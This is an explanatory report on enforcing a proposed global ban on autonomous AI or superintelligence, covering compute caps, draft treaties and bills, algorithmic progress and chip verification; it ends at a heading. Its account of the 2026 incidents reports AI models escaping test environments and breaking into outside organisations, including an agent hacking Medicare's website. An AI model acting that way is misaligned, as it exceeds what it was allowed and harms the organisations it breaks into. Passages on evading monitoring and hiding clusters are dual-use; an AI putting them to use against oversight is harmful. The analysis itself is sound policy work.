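# Surveillance and enforcement powers needed to police a global ban on autonomous AI

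## What would a global ban on autonomous AI prohibit, and who proposes one?

A global ban on autonomous AI would prohibit building or running highly capable AI systems that can work across many fields and act without a person directing each step. No country has enacted one, but researchers, campaigners and, since September 2026, legislators in London and Washington have proposed texts that come close, mostly as bans on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They worry that people could permanently lose control of such a system, and many of them consider human extinction a possible result. Some opponents argue that a ban would forfeit great benefits or give a rival state the lead. Others focus on enforcement, because whoever could check every computer that might run a forbidden system would hold considerable power over everyone else. How much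 power depends on what exactly the law forbids.

### From a model to an agent

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large file of numbers called weights that determine the system's output for a given input. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights slightly after each batch, until the outputs are roughly what the developer intended. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can then run the trained model, a process called inference, as often as they like.

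Training runs are usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ (four trillion trillion) FLOP. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Developing frontier models takes thousands of specialised chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer.

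A chat model produces an answer and stops, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent runs the same sort of model in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account. The model outputs a next step, such as a search. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next one. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it, and no person approves the steps in between.

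An agent's operator can restore human approval, for example by making the program wait for a click before each payment. Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and much of it depends on settings that the operator can change in minutes. It also depends on the model. Developers train models specifically for long tasks, and a model that is bad at them makes a bad agent whatever software surrounds it.

### Compute, capability and autonomy

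A law against dangerous AI must define what it forbids, and it could do so by training compute, capability or autonomy. A compute limit would forbid any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A capability limit would forbid any model above a set level of ability, however the developer reached it. An autonomy limit would allow a model to advise a person but not to act alone.

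The three rules give different results in a simple case. Suppose a firm downloads gpt-oss-120B and uses it in two ways. Staff type questions about suppliers into a chat window, and an agent built on the same weights handles purchasing. The agent compares offers, writes to suppliers and places orders without human approval.

| Rule | Chat assistant | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on new training | The existing file stays lawful; training another model of this size does not | The same |
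| Ban on superintelligence | Lawful: the model is far from better than humans at everything | Lawful, for the same reason |
| Ban on general AI acting without approval | Lawful | Unlawful |

Under the compute cap, the firm's conduct does not matter, because any offence took place in a data center before the firm got the file. The capability rule requires someone to test the model and judge the results. Only the autonomy rule distinguishes between the two uses, based on what happens inside the firm's own software.

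### What each proposal would forbid

None of the main proposals bans autonomy by itself. The closest is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* would ban systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but allow those with only one or two of these properties. It would allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is neither general nor autonomous, and an assistant that a person directs at every turn, which is not autonomous. The purchasing agent above is harder to place, because each property is a matter of degree and someone has to decide how much of each is too much. Aguirre, too, relies heavily on limits on computing power for enforcement.

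The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement includes no mechanism for carrying out the ban. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues. Signatories come from both major US political camps, and Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The proposed ban covers superintelligence rather than autonomous AI, but its condition that the system be controllable reflects a similar concern.

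Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an example of what such a ban could look like, based mainly on limiting compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft would also control chips and restrict research into methods that advance AI without more compute. People could keep using today's models, apparently including agents built on them, for acceptable purposes. The aim is to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, which might quickly lead to superintelligence. But the FLOP limit is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Models trained at a fixed scale also get better every year as methods and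 data improve. The drawbacks they list are lost benefits, the end of the American lead, the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors, and "some pathways for authoritarian risk", which they judge smaller than on the present course.

In Britain, ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit run by Andrea Miotti, has drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence. *UK ASI Draft Bill*, its short statement of purpose, presents a domestic ban as the first step toward an international agreement. The bill, titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its capabilities to neutralise, circumvent or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition applies whether or not a human is giving the orders. It would include a system that generals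 could use to disable another country's police, provided the system could do the same to Britain's.

The draft covers autonomy under what it calls precursors to superintelligence. One group of precursors consists of the skills of breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the AI can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where human involvement is nominal, or where people merely supply resources or follow the system's directions. Work designed to materially improve such a skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, and doing so intentionally or recklessly carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

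Another precursor is automated AI research, and in this one line of work the draft does criminalise the pursuit of autonomy. A system has "material autonomy" if it sets or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Intentionally working toward AI that does a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy is an offence, again with a maximum sentence of life. This is much narrower than a ban on agents. It would not cover the purchasing agent, but it might cover a coding agent inside an AI company, depending on how often an engineer reviews the agent's plans.

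Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill has the same definition of superintelligence and the same plan to restrict its precursors and seek a worldwide ban.

The American bill combines a capability ban with a compute rule. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would permanently prohibit two kinds of system. The first has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty",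 the loss of their right to operate. The bill would also commit the United States to pursue agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Under the bill's definition, the first part covers AI that "surpasses" human cognitive abilities across most fields, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This is narrower than a definition covering AI that matches those abilities across a broad range of tasks. Under that broader definition, a prosecutor could at least argue that systems already on sale qualify. Under either definition, a regulator would face the practical difficulty raised in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* of determining when improvements across many abilities add up to something forbidden.

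The House version of the bill would temporarily pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure each year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. The threshold is ten times MIRI's, and the pause would not cover gpt-oss-120B, which was trained with half the bill's threshold. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order dangerous systems to be modified, cut off from the internet or disabled.

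The bans mostly cover autonomous AI indirectly, even though their supporters talk about autonomy. Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems", but nothing in the definition his organisation drafted corresponds to that phrase. When he presented his bill, Sanders spoke of machines that could act independently of human control.

### The events of 2026 and the state of the law

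Much of this talk stems from a series of incidents in mid-2026. According to Mondaq, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the models connected to the internet. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had in June hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and accessed non-public files, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

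These cases are good evidence that agents can take serious unauthorised actions under current supervision. They are weaker evidence for a ban on superintelligence, since none of the systems involved could overpower a state. In ControlAI's scheme, they would be relevant to the precursor skill of breaking into computers, while a rule against unapproved action would have covered them directly.

More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers did not rule out narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons was due to debate the issue again on 26 October, and the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to call for binding restrictions and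 an international agreement, according to an article published that day (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading, the debate on its general principle, on 13 November. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

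Sanders introduced the American bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. Both versions went to committee, and neither has passed. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce this one when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to TechRadar. Trump's administration opposes heavy regulation. The AI companies and the bill's sponsors disagree about more than how strict the rules should be. On 30 November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the most advanced work, which might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. In the same post he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO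 Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Casar answered the same night that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned.

A global ban would need at least the United States and China to take part, and their talks have had more modest aims. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks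 contains this. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* covers a later interview in which Trump said that he and Xi both want reasonable safety rules and would work on them together. In Shenzhen he had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to include an agreement with inspectors and a worldwide limit on training.

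## Why would banning autonomy take more intrusive monitoring than capping training compute?

Banning autonomy would take more intrusive monitoring because the ban regulates how people use a finished model, which they can run on a few chips in any office. Autonomous use looks the same from outside as permitted use, so enforcers would have to see the instructions, the outputs, the actions that follow and whether a person approved them. A cap on training compute is easier to monitor because the training it covers happens in few places and leaves large physical traces. This argument is mostly sound, but the difference shrinks as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, because a training cap then needs closer monitoring too.

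### What shows from outside

Companies that build the leading models buy huge amounts of compute because it has reliably improved performance, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Purchases on that scale are hard to hide. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to spot from their size and power draw, according to Scher and colleagues, and intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth as large. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect finding them to become quite difficult below 100.

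The draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would probably miss some clusters near that size. A cap on large training runs can still work despite these misses, because sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit for training. Training much faster requires many more chips, which makes the cluster easier to find.

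At a known site, inspectors can also distinguish training from inference without reading anyone's data, at least with present methods. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results and need very fast connections, while inference works with much slower ones. If the operator installs slow cables between the chips, the site can run models but not train large ones. The draft makes heavy demands on AI developers, who would have to give inspectors their training code and access to their data for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. But few organisations train at that scale, so most people would never be inspected.

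### Adding autonomy to a finished model

None of these checks would catch the purchasing agent from the earlier example, because the software that turns gpt-oss-120B into an agent changes no weights and so uses no training compute. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters (chiefly its weights), and their controls on methods exclude anything that leaves the parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. A person can therefore turn a lawful chat model into an agent without doing any training that counts towards the cap.

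Some models make poor agents until developers train them further after pre-training, the long initial run on large amounts of data. This further training, called post-training, has generally used much less compute than pre-training, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett says this may change because developers are spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

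The draft treaty would forbid post-training above 10²³ FLOP on models that already exist when it takes effect, but runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. So the owner of sixteen H100s could spend a week training one of these models on long tasks without telling anyone. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using those with public weights.

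### Why inspectors would have to read the work

Running an agent takes little hardware. The model gpt-oss-120B has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits each, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. So the purchasing agent could run on one chip, a sixteenth of the amount the draft leaves unmonitored.

When a chat assistant and an agent run on the same chip with the same weights, they do the same kind of computation, and neither power use nor cabling reliably distinguishes them. The difference is whether a person or a program acts on the output. To find out which, an inspector has to examine a record of the model's inputs and outputs and the programs connected to it.

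Even a complete record of an AI system's actions may not show whether a person made the decisions. The record might show a click on an "approve" button just before an order to a supplier, but a script could have clicked it, or an employee could have approved four hundred orders that morning without reading any. To find out whether someone reviewed the order, an inspector has to study how the firm's staff work, and in doing so sees prices, contracts and private letters unrelated to the ban.

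Timing can sometimes reveal autonomy without anyone reading the content. If a model's outputs trigger a new action every two seconds all night, no person is checking them, and a hosting company could spot that pattern without opening a message. But an operator who knows about the check can slow the agent down or divide its work among several accounts, so timing would catch careless violators more often than determined ones.

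Inspections would also have to be more frequent. A large training run lasts weeks or months and cannot easily move elsewhere. The operator of an agent can remove the approval step at any time and restore it when an inspector arrives, so occasional announced visits would be nearly useless.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They note that AI companies already scan customers' requests for attempts to make biological weapons, but that it is unclear how much the scans miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on certain AI research. One is to monitor the content of inference, but only on chips that their owners have declared. Scher warns that AI systems are trivial to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially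 small models that run on consumer hardware. He also argues that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. That may be true of an AI system working on its own in a laboratory, but the log of an AI purchasing agent also records its owner's business.

### How fast a compute cap erodes

So far, the compute cap looks much less intrusive than the autonomy ban. That advantage depends on dangerous training runs staying large, and the two-year figure for sixteen H100s shows how it could disappear.

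Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use eight-bit numbers and run at half their theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval, in about 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

Now suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r* each year. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will need 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. If *r* is 3, the divisor after four years is 3⁴ = 81, and the capability needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Training it was illegal and impractical on a small cluster, but the same sixteen chips would now finish in nine days, using only slightly more compute than the level at which the draft requires approval.

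The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold a year.

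Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and finds faster efficiency gains than earlier work, though the results are broadly consistent. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability fell. The median across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 60-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the author's best guess as tenfold.

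*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate of about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, based on a reconstruction of the gains from individual innovations. The next table applies each rate to a capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time on 16 H100s after two years | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
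|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 166 days | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 81 days | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 7 days | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 days | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 5 hours | 1.1 |

These figures are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their margins of error are included. The essay's guess of tenfold has an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach top marks on most benchmarks, which makes long trends hard to measure. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. The statistical method behind the threefold estimate treats all companies' methods at any given time as equally good. Parker Whitfill, a critic cited in the essay, argued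 that this could make the estimate far too high or too low.

The highest rates cannot continue for long. After four years at 60-fold a year, sixteen H100s would need only about five seconds, which is implausible. MIRI's author expects about 20-fold over the coming year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The threefold rate covers only pre-training, while the 16-fold and 60-fold rates include post-training and measure catching up to a level that another model has already reached. Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a new model on a stronger one's output. Epoch AI describes an early case in which a smaller version of the model BERT kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities and took 3 percent of its training compute. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a ban on agents like today's, since those agents already exist and other models can learn from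 them. It probably overstates the rate for superintelligence, which nobody has built.

At any of these rates, a regulator must keep lowering the limits to maintain the same protection. At threefold a year, a limit of sixteen H100s has to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try, so their draft also restricts research into better methods.

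### Whether small clusters are enough for research

Better methods do not appear by themselves. If researchers needed large clusters to discover them, a compute cap would slow its own erosion.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap set at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

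Caps may block more innovations than the finding about eight H100s suggests. The catalog gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other thirteen used more than 10²² FLOP, so many of them may have needed larger clusters. The two caps would also have blocked different innovations, so together they would have stopped more than either alone. For example, one technique for dividing training among many chips took almost no operations but needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Published papers also leave out failed experiments and, often, later tests at larger scale.

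Researchers with few chips could also run them for longer, drop weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small machines, which supports Barnett's conclusion. But among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this trend and a similar one in hardware use continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might then slow progress.

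Scher draws an uncomfortable conclusion from Barnett's count because he considers a cluster of fewer than eight H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable". But he points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence for this second point. They trained small language models with and without various innovations, and compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Most individual changes cut the compute needed by less than half, and the saving did not seem to depend on scale. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of their experiments, and they extrapolate a gain of several hundredfold at the compute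 levels of 2023. The other innovation that helps more at large scale is Chinchilla, a rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. They estimate that methods became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that these two changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from applying a few good ideas to ever larger amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of models that use only part of their network for each input. As these models grow, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A cap would stop the growth in compute, and progress would start from today's Transformers, so the historical threefold rate might fall considerably.

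The weakness of this result is that it extrapolates from experiments using at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to conclusions about 10²³ FLOP, as Epoch AI objects. The experiments also leave out better training data, reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. The essay's author suspects that data explain much of the recent progress, since models have kept improving while training compute grew little.

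Barnett's catalog also weakens the case that a compute cap would prevent the research that could undermine it. The original Transformer paper's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in eleven weeks at the speed assumed above. So a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could have run the reported experiments behind both of the innovations that brought the largest gains at scale, though it could not have confirmed that the gains continue in the largest models. A cap therefore seems likely to slow but not end the search for better methods.

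### Lighter rules and their reach

A government could avoid much of the intrusion by forbidding companies to sell agents or host them for customers. Many people use the strongest models through a few providers' servers, and those providers could remove the tools that let a model act. An inspector could check this by opening an account and asking the service to carry out a task. Nobody would have to read customers' messages, and most firms would lose access to ready-made agents.

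The rule would not stop people who build the loop themselves. A customer can write a short program that sends requests to an ordinary chat model and acts on the answers. The provider sees what looks like a long conversation and has to examine its timing or content to learn more, which again means monitoring users. The rule also would not cover a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own chip, or the agents that AI companies use internally to speed up their research. That internal use is the one that most worries many supporters of a ban.

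The most capable agents may still need large clusters, which inspectors can find. Models that reason at length before they answer cost substantially more to run, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Running thousands of strong agents at once also takes many chips. Monitoring large clusters could therefore limit mass deployment. It would also cover the leading developers, which matters because the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 arose in tests of their own models.

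It would do little against a single agent. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for a model with about a trillion weights at eight bits each. Small models are also improving. Epoch AI finds that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, a 2020 model that took the same amount of training compute. At four bits each, gpt-oss-20b's roughly 20 billion weights take up about ten gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

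Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting only training. If nobody trains a system that could cause a catastrophe, governments do not have to watch what finished systems do. Once such a system exists, they would also have to control inference, which "would require more invasive measures". In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running the existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is already becoming outdated, because by 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when a treaty took effect.

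A limit on training could still keep models from becoming much stronger, which may be enough for a ban on superintelligence for some years. But it comes too late for a ban on autonomous AI, because capable agents are already in use and anyone can copy the open-weight models that run some of them.

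## What powers would inspectors need over chips and data centers?

Inspectors would need the power to approve or refuse training runs, keep a register of every sizeable group of AI chips, monitor what those chips do, and enter suspected sites at a day's notice. The states backing them would also need ways to stop a project that continued anyway, from sanctions up to military strikes. The MIRI draft treaty includes all of these powers. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons contain versions of many of them, and intelligence services can already find the largest data centers. Small clusters are harder to find because inspectors would have to investigate purchases and people instead of relying on photographs of buildings.

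### Who would decide

The draft divides authority between two bodies. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy and needs consensus for any new measure. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections, tracks chips and updates the technical definitions. Its director-general can change the training limits or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

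The technical body must also give the US and Chinese governments everything it learns, unfiltered, while each government runs its own verification. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on this, since neither would rely on an international agency's word about the other.

### Permission to train

Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² FLOP would have to report it beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the facility, and training could start only once both had approved it in writing. They would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities.

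The technical body could make exceptions to the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

Inspectors have broad power to refuse a run because the text does not specify what grounds they need. A Chinese inspector could therefore block an American company's run, or vice versa, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work in advance. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they will still have read a competitor's training code.

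### Registering and moving the chips

The treaty would give each country 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count. Chips in separate places would also count if fast connections joined them or they worked together on one task. Each government would submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving any of the chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

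Owners would keep ownership of their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is and accept monitoring equipment. A university laboratory with forty H100s would have to send them to a monitored site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, though it might be for a laboratory that keeps its chips in-house to protect patient records.

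Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory through testing, packaging and sale until someone installed it in a declared cluster. This is one of the more practical parts of the plan because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. A factory inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could cap the world's yearly output.

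Under the export rules, countries outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips. They would also need the technical body's permission to buy any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, including the processors in smartphones.

Factory tracking does not cover chips already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill ten data centers of 10,000 chips each. Many of these chips may be in places the Chinese authorities know about, but foreign inspectors will not find them through the manufacturers' sales records.

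### What inspectors could find

The next table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates for clusters of different sizes with the 700 watts that one H100 draws. The last column gives the date by which clusters of each size would be on the register under their suggested timetable.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it | On the register by |
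|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy to find | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Uncertain | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Harder still | Year 2 |

The treaty gives countries 120 days for every covered cluster, but the accompanying timetable allows two years for clusters with 16 to 100 chips. If the timetable is realistic, many countries would miss the treaty's deadline by more than a year and a half.

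The rows for 100 and 1,000 chips matter most because a hidden cluster in that range could complete a prohibited training run in twelve days to four months, and no one can guarantee that inspectors would find it in that time. Larger clusters are easier to find, and much smaller ones are too slow for now.

Very large data centers are easier to detect because they need their own substations and give off heat that satellites can see. Inspectors can visit any site that draws an unusual amount of power, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure that none conceals a data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a government might evade detection, including building underground, pumping the heat into a lake and putting the chips inside a power plant.

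Satellites help only somewhat in finding clusters of 1,000 chips and not at all in finding clusters of 100. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Police looking for clusters this small would go through sales records, question technicians, watch repair shops and the black market, and pose as chip dealers in sting operations. Each reduction in the permitted cluster size therefore puts more ordinary buyers and sellers under investigation.

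Foreign inspectors could do little of this themselves. Scher and colleagues rule out cross-border stings because they would threaten sovereignty, so other countries would depend on the local police. The police would be no help if their own government owned the hidden chips, and other countries would then have to rely on spies, informants and spot checks of sales data.

### Watching chips in use

The draft provides for continuous on-site monitoring of registered clusters. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and repeat parts of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. They could also limit how fast the chips run or communicate with one another.

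If the technical body decides that these methods do not give enough assurance, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors check that it stays off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner. A company could lose the use of its data center because verification technology was not good enough, even if nothing suggested it had broken a rule.

The draft would also allow chips with built-in controls that let the Council disable them remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to use against a capable state that cheats in secret. Until then, they expect that inspectors would have to be on site.

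Military and intelligence data centers could face lighter inspections, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign otherwise. But a government that wanted to hide a project would naturally put it in one of these data centers.

### Two schemes for combining the checks

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation they require. Five need no permission from the suspected country: satellite images and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need that country's consent. Tracking chips' location and having chips report automatically would require chipmakers to add new features. Wasil and colleagues describe a way to evade each method and hope that using several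 together will cover the gaps in each.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from four things a verifier must establish: data centers really did the work they declared, that work complied with the rules, the known data centers did nothing else of significance, and there are no hidden ones. A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch nine out of ten false declarations but only three out of ten hidden data centers, a sensible cheat would hide a data center. The chance of detection would then be roughly 30 percent, and better checks on declarations would not raise it.

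Baker and colleagues want six layers of verification, each able to verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy a sample of the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Wasil and colleagues propose a less demanding scheme, which is better at finding data centers than at establishing what happens inside them. Their inspectors would read activity logs, but chips would probably need special features before they could keep such logs reliably.

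The technical layers are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until substantial further research is done. The layers based on people could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

Neither scheme shows that the MIRI limit of 16 chips is enforceable. Baker and colleagues confine their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. They consider whistleblowers and interviews unreliable for detecting small-scale use of advanced models, because so few people need to know about it. Power sensors would miss it too, since a small job's power use can fall within the measurement error. Features inside the chips and devices on the network might work, but they still need years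 of development before a rival state could trust them.

### Challenge inspections and force

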